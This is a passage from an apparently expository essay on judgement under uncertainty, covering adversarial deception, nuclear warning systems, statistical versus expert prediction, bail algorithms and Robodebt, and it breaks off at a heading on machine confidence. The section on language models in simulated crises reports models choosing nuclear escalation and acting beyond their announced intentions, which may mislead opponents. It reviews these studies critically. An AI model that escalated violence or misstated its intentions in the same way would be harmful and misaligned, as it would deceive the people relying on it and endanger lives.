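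Records of nuclear warnings fortunately contain no real attacks, so only exercises can show how often people or programs would miss one. Examiners could mix simulated attacks with simulated faults and count the false alarms and misses by people and by programs. Fogarty recommended a similar exercise for ships, in which some of the incoming target drones would imitate airliners and the others would be hostile. Crews who know they are in an exercise may be bolder or more careful than they would be in a real alert. Running exercises on the real warning computers can also cause false alarms, as a simulated attack did in November 1979.

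## When an opponent controls the evidence

The faulty chip that caused the false alarms of June 1980 produced the same kind of error whether or not anyone knew how to recognise it, but an enemy can adapt. If enemies learn that officers dismiss a warning of only five missiles, they can open an attack with five. When the missing fact is another party's intention, that party can hide, fake or change it, and the intention may itself depend on what the decision-maker seems likely to do.

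### Types and bluffs

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, complained that game theorists had almost always assumed that players know the rules of their game, including one another's aims, options and knowledge. He called games in which players lack this knowledge games of incomplete information. They are hard to analyse because what I should do depends on what I think you want, on what I think you think I want, and so on without end.

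Harsanyi solved this by imagining that the game begins with a lottery that gives each player a type. According to Econlib, a type is a set of preferences and beliefs about the other players' types. Each player sees only his own type, but everyone knows the odds of the lottery, so players can use Bayes' rule to work out their beliefs about one another. The drawback is that all players must start from the same odds. Hostile governments may not, since each may assume that its own peaceful aims are obvious to the other.

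An invented example shows how types work. A neighbouring state has massed troops on the border. Two in ten governments in its position intend to invade, and they always mass troops first. The other eight want only a concession and may mass troops as a bluff. The defender loses 40 if it concedes. If it resists, it loses 100 against an invader and nothing against a bluffer, so it should resist when the chance of invasion is below 40%. A bluffer gains 40 if the defender concedes and loses 10 if the defender resists.

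Suppose the defender has always resisted, so bluffers have never massed troops. Every recorded massing preceded an invasion, and a program trained on that record would put the chance of invasion at 100%. The defender now adopts the program and concedes whenever troops appear. Once the bluffers notice, they all mass troops, and only 20% of massings come from invaders. The program's estimate was accurate for past massings, but acting on it changed the bluffers' behaviour.

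Going back to resisting every time doesn't work for long either, because the bluffers would stop again and the defender would fight only real invaders. The situation is stable when bluffers mass troops three times in eight and the defender concedes at random one time in five. Massed troops then mean a 40% chance of invasion, and nobody can do better by changing plans. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players Part II* calls this a Bayesian equilibrium point. A bluffer can exploit a defender whose response is certain, so randomness is useful here, though it looked absurd in a warning system for rare attacks.

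A signal is conclusive only if a bluffer would be worse off sending it even when the defender believes it. If massing troops reduced the sender's payoff by 50 whatever happened next, nobody would do it to win a concession worth 40.

### Decoys, camouflage and crafted inputs

The same thing can happen to a sensor's error rates. A hypothetical image classifier flags 90% of tanks and wrongly flags 1% of other vehicles. In an area with 100 tanks and 5,000 other vehicles, it gives 90 correct alarms and 50 false ones. The enemy then puts out 400 dummy tanks, which the classifier also flags 90% of the time, and later covers the real tanks with netting that cuts their detection rate to 30%.

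| Situation | Real tanks flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the enemy adapts | 90 | 50 | 64% |
| With decoys | 90 | 410 | 18% |
| With decoys and camouflage | 30 | 410 | 7% |

The classifier is the same throughout. Elkan's formula for correcting for a changed base rate would not help, because it assumes that tanks and other vehicles each look as they did before. A distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was built on and the cases it is now used on. Here the enemy causes the shift on purpose and chooses the one that does the most harm.

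An enemy who obtains a copy of the classifier can search for paint patterns that defeat it. Suppose it correctly recognises a tank under 999 patterns in 1,000. By testing 10,000 patterns in advance, the enemy can expect to find about ten that fool it, and can then paint one of them on every tank. The classifier would then fail on nearly every tank. Its measured error rate of one in 1,000 would no longer apply, because that rate was an average over patterns that nobody had chosen to fool it. With trained classifiers, such a search can find changes that cause errors but are so slight that a person would hardly notice them.

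People also fall for decoys, and armies invented camouflage to deceive them. But an enemy can't test a trick ten thousand times on a copy of a particular officer, as it can with a classifier. A trick that fools a classifier will also fool every copy of it, while the next officer may not fall for the same trick. A second sensor helps if it measures something that is hard to fake along with the first, such as the heat of a running engine. The defender also has to keep checking some alarms on the ground, because last year's error rate was measured before the enemy adapted.

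### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Fear of the other side can be dangerous even when neither side is lying. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether each side's fear of the other's fear could multiply the chance of war, even if both were rational and understood their predicament. In an invented example of how this could happen, two nuclear powers can each hold fire or strike, and one side's payoffs are as follows.

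| | The other side holds | The other side strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 10 | −50 |
| Strike | 8 | −10 |

If the other side will certainly hold, holding is better, so neither government wants a war for its own sake. Let q be the chance that the other side strikes. Holding is worth 10 × (1 − q) − 50q, or 10 − 60q. Striking is worth 8 × (1 − q) − 10q, or 8 − 18q. Holding is therefore better only while 42q is less than 2, which means

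q < 1/21 ≈ 4.8%.

On these figures, a government that is 95% sure the other side will hold back should still attack it. The invented alarm left a 9% chance of attack, which would be more than enough to justify attacking.

Suppose there is a 2% chance that the other side is an aggressor who will strike regardless. That is below the threshold, so neither government strikes. But suppose also that an otherwise peaceful opponent has a warning system with a 3% chance of a false alarm during the crisis, and would strike if it sounded. The chance of being struck is now 2% + 98% × 3%, or about 4.9%, which is above the threshold, so striking first is better. The opponent can work this out, which gives it a reason to strike as well. Each government therefore has an interest in the accuracy of the other's warning system.

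Lowering the threshold for an alarm, the usual remedy for missed attacks, can make attacks more likely. In *The strategy of conflict*, Schelling points out that a warning system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking plane, and that, for a given outlay, making one error less likely makes the other more likely. A government that lowers its threshold to catch more attacks therefore also becomes more likely to attack by mistake. If its opponent knows this, the opponent has more reason to strike first.

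Fear can also grow without any false alarm. Suppose governments differ only in how much they value a successful surprise attack, and each knows how common each type of government is but not which type it faces. A successful attack is worth 12 to the 2% who are aggressors, 9.5 to another 3%, and 8 to the remaining 95%. The aggressors strike. Facing a 2% chance of attack, a government in the 3% group gets 8.8 from holding and 9.1 from striking, so it strikes too. That raises the chance of attack to 5%, and the ordinary governments now get 7.0 from holding and 7.1 from striking. Every government therefore strikes, although 98% would have held if they had been sure the other side would.

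This proves that rational players can fall into such a spiral, but it does not show how likely one is. The spiral requires finely balanced payoffs and governments that act on differences of a tenth of a point. The proof also shows what would stop the spiral. Schelling, in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), argued for forces that could survive an attack, partly to protect against an enemy who strikes pre-emptively or because of a false alarm. If survivable forces cut the loss from 50 to 20 for a side that is struck while holding, the threshold rises from 4.8% to 16.7%. The 3% group then holds, and so does everyone else except the aggressors.

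### Scoring the enemy's intentions

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union tried to calculate the danger of an American attack. *A Cold War Conundrum*, a CIA monograph (Fischer, 1997), describes how Soviet intelligence went on alert in 1981 and began an intelligence-collection programme called RYaN, after the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". The National Security Archive (2018) published speeches in which Yuri Andropov, then head of the Soviet security service, the KGB, told his officers the reasons for the programme.

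Agents looked for signs that NATO was preparing to strike, and a special KGB unit ran a computer model called VRYAN. According to The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War*, the model dated from 1979 and used military, political and economic indicators. The main American account of the model is a secret 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB). The board wrote that the model was supposed to measure the balance of strength objectively and warn when the Soviet Union had fallen so far behind that it might need to attack first. Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* quotes the board's figure of more than 40,000 weighted elements in the model.

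Relative strength is a poor guide to intentions. An American government that planned to attack would have built more missiles, but so would a frightened one, and the score would have moved the same way in both cases. Adding up indicators can also exaggerate the danger if they share a cause. Ten signs that all come from a single military exercise are no better evidence than one, and two sensors with a common fault give false confidence for the same reason.

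PFIAB found that Soviet leaders had been "highly dependent" on the model during the war scare. According to the Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War*, Soviet documents show that concern about war in the autumn of 1983 reached the Politburo and the General Staff, and Soviet estimates of the risk peaked between 1982 and 1984. Petrov's false alarm came in the middle of this period. But the programme began because Soviet leaders were already afraid, so the evidence does not show how much of their fear the model's scores caused and how much was already there. Historians still disagree about how close the scare came to war.

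The board's harshest conclusion was that the United States may have "inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger", according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015). American leaders knew their own intentions, but if the board was right, they were wrong about what Soviet leaders believed those intentions to be. Beliefs about the other side's beliefs are the second step in Harsanyi's regress.

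### Retaliation without discretion

Soviet leaders also worried that no one would be able to give the order to retaliate. Leonid Brezhnev died in 1982 and his successor, Andropov, in early 1984, after a long illness. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB) thought the authority to release nuclear weapons was "held captive" to these changes of leader. Perimeter, a Soviet system of the 1980s often called the Dead Hand, was meant to send launch orders to the missiles even if a first strike had killed the leadership. Accounts differ on how much of it was automated.

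The argument for automating retaliation is that it makes a threat believable. Suppose an attacker would gain 20 from an attack and lose 100 if the defender retaliated. It will attack if it thinks the chance of retaliation is below 20%. Surviving leaders who have just lost their country have little to gain from destroying another, so an attacker might put the chance that they would retaliate at 10%. If a machine is 90% certain to retaliate, the attacker's expected loss from attacking is 70. The defender is safer because it can no longer reconsider. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz which suggest that people may find automated nuclear threats more credible for this reason.

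Automation also removes the person who might have recognised a false warning. Suppose it cuts the yearly chance of an attack from 0.5% to 0.1%, and a mistaken launch would be as bad as an attack. The system is then worth having only if it raises the yearly chance of a mistaken launch by less than 0.4 percentage points. Nobody could establish that from experience, because 95% confidence would require about 750 years without a mistaken launch. An opponent who knows about this risk must also add it to the chance of being struck. In the reciprocal-fear example, that chance needed to rise by only a few percentage points to start a war.

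Engineers can make mistakes less likely by having the system wait for signs of nuclear explosions on home territory, which are much harder to produce by accident than a false radar track. Assured retaliation also gives leaders a reason to wait, because they no longer have to launch on a doubtful warning to avoid losing the chance to respond. Automation could therefore make accidental war less likely if it replaces a policy of launching on warning, but more likely if it acts on the same warnings that officers now have time to doubt. Keeping the system secret removes much of the benefit, since it can deter only an opponent who knows about it.

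### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have begun to test how large language models, the programs behind chatbots, behave when another party's intentions are hidden. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran games in which copies of one model controlled eight fictional nations. Each game lasted 14 turns and offered 27 actions, from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers ran ten games for each combination of five models and three scenarios.

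None of the five language models showed a statistically significant de-escalation in any scenario. They tended to build up their armed forces, and some games escalated suddenly and without an obvious pattern. In the scenario that began without a conflict, nuclear attacks made up about 0.2% of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, while GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 launched none. The rate was 7% for GPT-4-Base, which gave "We have it! Let's use it" as one of its reasons for a nuclear attack. This version of GPT-4 had not received the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers.

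These models are now several generations old, and Rivera and colleagues presented their games as a proof of concept. Many of the fictional nations had conflicting goals from the start, and the researchers did only limited testing of how prompt wording affected the results. They noted that people tend to be more cautious in similar games, but their own games had no human players. Another 2024 study, by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, very sensitive to how the scenario was framed, and unable to represent meaningful differences between opponents.

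Payne's own tournament used newer models and longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers over 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The two sides moved at the same time. Nuclear-level actions had a 5–15% chance of accidentally becoming more severe, and the opponent could not tell an accident from a deliberate choice.

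At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. The rates for each model were as follows.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear attack or went further | Reached full strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

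Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war in one game. GPT-5.2 reached it in two, when accidents escalated less extreme choices. No model used any of the eight options for making a concession, even when it was losing.

The games also showed how a player's record can mislead its opponents. When Claude chose low-level actions, they matched its announcements 84% of the time. When it chose actions in the middle of the range, up to and including first nuclear use, they went further than it had announced 70% of the time. An opponent who judged Claude's honesty by its low-level actions would have been badly wrong about the mid-range ones, and Claude's opponents did not adapt. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all of those it played against other models. With a deadline, it escalated sharply and won six games out of eight. Gemini twice cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint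 just before GPT-5.2 launched its final attack. It is unclear whether the restraint was deliberate deception, but it misled Gemini's forecasts either way.

On one of those occasions, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding a real strike, but still forecast only another threat. In one game, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks", then escalated to a strategic nuclear threat on the same turn. If awareness of error means letting the possibility of error change one's decision, these statements neither show it nor rule it out, since a player can weigh a risk and reasonably decide to take it.

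The rules of Payne's game make that reading more plausible. The side that took the more severe action generally gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and a large enough lead won the game. People told to win might have escalated too, but no people played under these rules. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) describes the alarming headlines about "bloodthirsty" AI that such experiments have produced. These headlines imply that the models are disposed to escalate, but the escalation may partly be a response to the scoring.

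The prompts may also have influenced the results. Payne gave the models leaders and arsenals based on the early Cold War, and in one scenario he told the aggressor that its opportunity might not come again. He replies that the three models behaved very differently with the same profiles, so the profiles did not determine the results. This is a fair answer about the differences between models, but a different prompt might still have made all three more peaceful. Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding, and that he can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from the effect of the scenarios that had one.

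*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) varies only the language of the prompt. Every model receives the same history of nine escalating rounds between two fictional nations, only one of which has nuclear weapons, and advises that nation on the tenth and last round. The paper's full title suggests trying Japanese to avoid a recommendation to strike. The language of a briefing contains no information about what the enemy intends, so a model whose advice changes with the language is responding to something other than the evidence.

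## Statistical rules compared with expert judgement

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) notes that human experts who see the same case twice often reach different conclusions. Language models also give different answers to the same evidence. A fixed rule always gives the same answer, though it can repeat the same mistake every time. Psychologists have compared expert judgement with fixed rules since the 1950s. Their results bear on the fifth premise of the argument for human judgement, that people take possible error into account well enough to make up for any accuracy they lack.

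### From twenty studies to 136

The American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. In these studies, experts (mostly clinical psychologists) and simple statistical formulas predicted the same outcomes, such as academic success or violence. The formulas used only part of the information the experts had, yet they were more accurate in almost every study. Meehl thought this was partly because clinicians forgot about base rates when discussing an individual patient.

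*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of health and behaviour. A mechanical method uses a fixed procedure to turn data into a prediction. Mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. They did better in 63 of the studies and the experts in 8, with no difference in the other 65. When the two are equally accurate, the formula is usually preferable because it costs less. The experts did relatively worse when the data included a clinical interview. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) had already concluded that the mechanical method was almost always at least as good as the experts.

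The formulas had an advantage in these studies because every sign was weak, so accuracy depended on combining many of them consistently. Kahneman and Klein could find no study in this tradition in which clinicians missed a highly reliable sign that the formula used, so these results don't show that experts overlook the obvious.

### Why crude addition is enough

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, asked how good a formula has to be to beat an expert. In one of his examples, a committee in the University of Oregon's psychology department rated applicants for graduate study, and the faculty rated the students some years later. The committee's ratings correlated 0.19 with the faculty's, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. Dawes took each student's test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their college,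 put the three on a common scale and gave them equal weight. This combined score correlated 0.48 with the faculty's ratings.

That comparison is weaker than it looks. The committee's figure rests on only 23 of the 111 students, because its rating scale had changed from year to year. In addition, the faculty could rate only students the committee had admitted. The committee had presumably turned down most applicants it rated poorly, so its ratings of the remaining students varied little. This probably lowered its correlation more than the formula's. But Dawes found the same pattern where the judges had not selected the people they judged, as in the first three rows of this table of correlations.

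| Prediction | Judges | Formula imitating each judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to past outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, by psychologists | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings of Oregon students, by the committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

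The second column of figures is the most surprising. Researchers produced it by fitting a formula to each judge's own answers, without using the true outcomes. The formula uses only information the judge had, but on average it predicts better than the judge does.

The likely explanation is that a judge's answers combine a steady policy with variation that has nothing to do with the case, such as the effects of fatigue or of the previous file. Suppose the policy has a correlation of v with the outcome and accounts for a share r of the variation in the judge's answers. If the rest is pure noise, the answers themselves have a correlation with the outcome of only

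v × √r.

For the Illinois judges, v is about 0.50 and their answers reached 0.33, which makes r about 0.44. On that reading, more than half of the variation in their answers was noise, which the formula removes while keeping their policy.

Dawes and a colleague drew 10,000 sets of random weights for each task, fixing only whether each fact should raise or lower the prediction. On average, formulas with these weights did about as well as the formulas that imitated the judges. The experts' useful contribution was therefore to know which facts matter and in which direction. The two researchers wrote that the trick is to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add". People are good at choosing the variables. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer. Their overall ratings of severity had almost no relation to how long the patients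 lived, but a formula using the features that the same doctors had recorded did predict survival.

Exact weights matter less than one might expect. If X and Y are unrelated facts on the same scale, the scores X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. Dawes says that weights fitted to past outcomes need at least 15 or 20 cases for each fact to beat equal weights on new cases. The table is consistent with this, since fitted weights did better than equal weights with 861 patients and 11 test scores, but worse with 90 Illinois students and 10 facts about each.

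This complicates Goldfarb and Lindsay's view that people have the advantage when data are sparse and judgement is difficult. Sparse data rule out an elaborate formula, but a crude one may still beat an expert if somebody knows which facts matter and whether each makes the outcome more or less likely. In war, an enemy can reverse what a fact indicates. In the earlier border example, massed troops were a sign of invasion until bluffers noticed that the defender was conceding.

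Equal weights can help when people disagree about values. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to adopt a hollow-point bullet, and civil liberties groups objected. Two researchers asked the policymakers which effects of a bullet mattered and asked ballistics experts to rate the available bullets on each effect. Since the policymakers couldn't agree on weights, the researchers weighted the effects equally. They found a bullet that was better than the old one at stopping an attacker and less likely to cause serious injury, and everyone accepted it. With any other weights, the choice would still have been one of only eight bullets, because each of the rest was worse than some other bullet on one of these two measures and no better on the other.

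Critics objected that a correlation doesn't measure how bad the different mistakes are. Dawes replied that most social choices involve picking the best from a group, for which a good ranking is enough. This is a fair answer for graduate admissions, but it doesn't cover an officer who must decide whether to respond to a single alarm. She needs a probability to compare with her threshold, and a rule can rank alarms perfectly while making every probability ten times too high.

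### The broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the best argument for overriding a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we learn that he has just broken his leg. Nobody sensible would stick to the 90%. The broken leg settles the matter, but such injuries are too rare for anyone to have included them in the formula. At the bridge, the drivers climbing down to wash in the river might be the same kind of rare, decisive evidence.

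People have some ability to notice such things. Kahneman and Klein count it as a sign of real expertise, and mention physicians who realise that a patient fits no familiar category and begin a deliberate search for the diagnosis. The more defensible version of the third premise requires a similar ability to respond well to signs that nobody listed.

People tend to see exceptions to a formula where there are none. When a prediction is yes or no, overriding the formula is right exactly when the formula is wrong. If a wrong yes and a wrong no are equally bad, overriding helps only in cases where the formula is wrong more than half the time.

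In an invented set of 1,000 cases, ten contain a broken leg, and the formula gets all ten wrong. It is right in 80% of the others, so its overall accuracy is 79.2%. An expert who overrides it in exactly those ten cases raises this to 80.2%. Another expert overrides it in the same ten cases but also in 90 ordinary ones. Her overrides correct 28 errors and create 72, which lowers the accuracy to 74.8%. They would improve on the formula only if she overrode it in no more than 16 ordinary cases for every ten real broken legs.

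Many needless overrides may be justified if they prevent one disaster, such as a strike on a convoy full of prisoners. Needless overrides do even less harm if overriding means sending the drone for another look rather than reversing the formula's answer. The reply to Meehl's example is therefore strongest when an override is final and a needless override does as much harm as a missed one.

Dawes suggests several reasons why people overrate the exceptions they make to statistical rules. They remember the person who succeeded despite a poor score and forget those who failed as expected. Some predictions are also self-fulfilling. A waiter who thinks that a table will tip badly gives it less attention, gets a small tip and concludes that he was right. An exception also often harms someone whom nobody notices. When a committee admits a low-scoring applicant because of a special talent, it turns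 away someone with a higher score, whose talents it may not have looked for.

Dawes proposes that clinicians write down their predictions beforehand and count how many come true. An organisation could do the same with overrides, but it would need enough of them for the count to be informative.

### Where expertise can grow

The psychologists Kahneman and Klein began from opposite experiences of intuition. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell how each would perform. Reports from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but his certainty persisted. Klein had studied fire commanders, who often thought of a single plan, imagined carrying it out and acted on it if they saw no problem. They usually succeeded. Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about intuition but found that they mostly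 agreed.

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agree that intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The situation must contain reliable signs of what will happen, and the expert must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Some could detect a dangerous infection before the blood test did, although at first they couldn't explain how.

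Misleading feedback can produce confident errors. An early twentieth-century physician seemed to be good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He felt their tongues to confirm each hunch but didn't wash his hands between patients, so he was infecting them and making his own predictions come true.

Warfare meets the first of these conditions. Kahneman and Klein class it with poker, as an activity in which luck plays a large part but the best moves reliably improve the odds. The second condition is harder to meet, because a poker player sees thousands of hands, while an officer may fight only a few battles against an enemy who changes his methods in between. Skill also belongs to particular tasks rather than whole professions. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by the psychologist James Shanteau that lists photo interpreters among the occupations in which experts do well and intelligence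 analysts among those in which they do badly. The officer at the bridge would have better reason to trust someone who identifies a truck in a photograph than someone who explains why the convoy is moving.

The Patriot operators of 2003 had trained for years against ballistic missiles and then had to recognise aircraft. Nuclear warning officers get plenty of practice, but only with false alarms, so experience on duty can't teach them what a real attack looks like.

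Long-term political forecasts fail the first condition. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent fifteen years collecting experts' forecasts of strategic and economic events and found them no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that the task is impossible. Decisions to start or continue a war often depend on such forecasts. American planners in Vietnam, for example, assumed they knew how many casualties the North would accept.

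Kahneman and Klein say that building a formula requires a trustworthy list of variables, a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, a benefit worth the expense and conditions that are unlikely to change. A surprise attack by a new enemy meets hardly any of these requirements, so a formula does not solve that problem either. Formulas do better than people in situations that are only slightly predictable, where people apply weak cues inconsistently, and in extremely regular work, such as running an airport train, where people sometimes stop paying attention.

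Human and machine forecasts can also be about equally accurate, as they were in *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, a study of people who forecast with a model's help. The people who could tell when the model would be useful were also the better forecasters. This selective trust is valuable, but it is a skill that the person in charge may not have.

People's confidence in their own judgement does not show whether they have such skills. Kahneman and Klein report that people feel sure when their information fits together, even if it is flimsy and redundant, like the decider who trusts two sensors wired to one faulty component. Some professionals, such as weather forecasters and engineers, do know their limits. They get clear feedback and face consequences for their errors, and they tend to decline questions outside their field. The fifth premise is therefore plausible for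 them, but much less so for a strategist whose errors take ten years to appear.

### Judges and bail

The studies behind Meehl's thesis were mostly small. In 2018 the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues tested the thesis on about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. A judge had to decide whether each defendant would wait for trial at home or, in effect, in jail. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to return to court, so the main task was prediction. The researchers trained a model to estimate that risk from each defendant's age, current charge and criminal record.

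The judges had released nearly half of the defendants whom the model ranked in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released failed to appear. In a simulation, following the model's ranking cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% with no more failures to appear. The researchers also built a formula that imitated the judges, and it did better than they did, as Dawes would have expected.

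These figures are based on incomplete data, because a court learns whether defendants would return only if it releases them. The records show what people did if a judge released them but the model would have jailed them. Nobody knows what would have happened if the court had followed the model and released somebody whom a judge jailed. The judge may have seen something relevant that was not in the file.

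Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of this problem by relying on differences in leniency between judges, to whom the courts assign cases more or less at random. Suppose two judges each see 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 fail to appear, and the strict judge releases 80, of whom 15 fail to appear. The model then selects ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail instead. If six of those ten were among the 18 who failed to appear, 80 people remain free and 12 of them fail to appear, three fewer than under the strict judge at the same release rate. This comparison requires no guess about how jailed defendants would have behaved, because the lenient judge released all 90 of the people the model chose from.

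The method shows only that a model can better choose which additional defendants to jail, not what would happen if it released people whom even lenient judges keep in jail. For the larger simulation, the researchers assumed that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar files. They still found gains under less favourable assumptions, though the size of the gains depends on the assumption used.

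Judges may also have other aims. One judge might care more about preventing a single violent crime than several missed court dates, and a model trained on court dates would then outperform her on a goal she wasn't pursuing. The researchers also found reductions in other outcomes, including violent crime, but this was a simulation in which judges couldn't disagree with the model and defendants couldn't adapt to it. The same missing outcomes also make it hard to establish whether a model treats Black and white defendants of equal risk alike.

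Not every formula that courts use has this advantage. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* describes an earlier experiment in which Dressel and Farid paid 400 people online to read short descriptions of real defendants and predict who would commit another crime within two years. These amateurs were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts. When researchers later did not tell participants whether each guess was correct, people did markedly worse than statistical models. Judges rarely get such feedback promptly either. *Psychological AI* criticises COMPAS for using more than 130 undisclosed variables without predicting better than such amateurs. It recommends a formula with a few selected facts and rounded weights, on the principle that less precision can mean better prediction. Such a formula descends from Dawes's equal weights,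 and judges and defendants could check it by hand.

### When a source disappears

The fifth premise is about more than accuracy. A decider might be less accurate on average but better at recognising when it knows too little, as many people would expect of humans. In 2020 the US Defense Intelligence Agency ran a small test of this, which its official Terry Busch described in Nextgov's *Artificial Intelligence Outperforms Human Analysts In This Key Area*.

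Four analysts and a machine learning system had to determine whether a ship was in American waters. With all the data available, they agreed that it was. The experimenters then removed the feed from the Automatic Identification System, by which ships broadcast their positions, leaving mainly social media posts and other public reports that mentioned the ship. The system's confidence fell more than the analysts' did, though Busch said the system still rated its answer as "pretty right".

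The result is the opposite of what defenders of human judgement would predict, but it is weak evidence. The test involved four analysts and one ship, and Nextgov calls the results preliminary and gives no confidence figures. A larger drop in confidence is also not always better. If such reports turn out to be true nine times in ten, an analyst who stays at 90% is right, and a machine's confidence of 60% is too low. To find out whether the analysts or the machine reacted better, the agency would have to repeat the test with many ships, including some in other places, and compare the stated confidence with what turned out to be true.

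The test also measured only what the two sides reported, not what they did. If neither side would have requested a satellite photograph after losing the feed, the machine's lower reported confidence would have made no practical difference. Busch attributed that lower confidence partly to the people who had built the system, and he warned that the agency had also seen a machine retrain itself in a way that introduced errors.

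### Robodebt

When a rule is wrong, applying it consistently repeats the error. From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, which became known as Robodebt, to find people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. Benefits depended on a person's fortnightly earnings, but the tax office supplied only annual incomes. When a person's annual income didn't match the earnings reported to the welfare agency, and the person didn't resolve the difference, the software spread the annual figure evenly over the period of employment on record, often the whole year.

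A woman might earn $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and spend the other half on benefits. The software would average her $26,000 income over the whole year and treat her as having earned $1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. Under a simplified version of the real rules, the full benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200. While out of work, she would be entitled to the full $600 and receive it. At an income of $1,000 she would be entitled to only $200, so the scheme would demand $400 for each of the 13 fortnights, or $5,200 that she didn't owe.

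The annual total was accurate, but it could not be used to distinguish this honest woman from someone who secretly earned $1,000 every fortnight, because both would have the same total. This is an identification problem, like trying to work out the number of finished flying bombs from the count of fuel controls. More tax data of the same kind would not have helped. Averaging works for people with steady incomes, but the scheme applied it to benefit claimants, many of whom work for only part of the year. For anyone in this woman's position, averaging always overstated income in the fortnights on benefit, because it moved wages from other fortnights into them.

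When Australia's Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it put the wrongly claimed debts at about A$1.76 billion, against some 433,000 people. By then the government had collected about A$750 million of this. In 2023 a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with legal powers, found the scheme unlawful and called it "crude and cruel". Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that the law did not allow debts to be calculated this way.

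The commission also criticised the scheme for shifting the burden of proof. Officials had previously asked employers for records when the figures didn't match. Under Robodebt, recipients had to show that they didn't owe the money, often with payslips or bank statements that were several years old. Recipients now bore most of the loss from a false alarm, so the agency that chose the rule had little financial reason to check it.

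The arrangement also made the feedback misleading. Someone who paid because they couldn't find an old payslip would look the same in the agency's accounts as someone who had owed the money. The typhoid doctor's patients confirmed his predictions in much the same way. Better feedback came from members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, who repeatedly rejected debts based on averaging. The government did not appeal against those rulings and continued averaging.

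Kahneman and Klein insist that people must keep supervising any formula that replaces human judgement. Robodebt strongly supports this, but it is a weaker argument for leaving the decisions to people. Ministers and officials chose the rule, had legal advice against it and ignored the rulings, and a caseworker told to average incomes would have produced the same debts more slowly. A different automatic rule would have avoided the false debts if it had flagged each mismatch, requested the fortnightly pay records from the employer and demanded no repayment until they arrived.

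## How machine learning systems estimate their own error

The Robodebt software calculated debts the same way for people with steady wages and people who had worked half the year, and its output did not show which debts were doubtful. Most machine learning systems do give some indication of doubt. A classifier, for example, usually attaches a probability to each possible answer, and engineers can program it to pass a case to a person when no answer is probable enough. The fourth premise of the argument for human judgement was that machines cannot grasp the stakes or doubt their own picture of a situation. Whether they can doubt it depends on how accurately they estimate their own error and whether those estimates change what they do.

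### Stated confidence and hit rates

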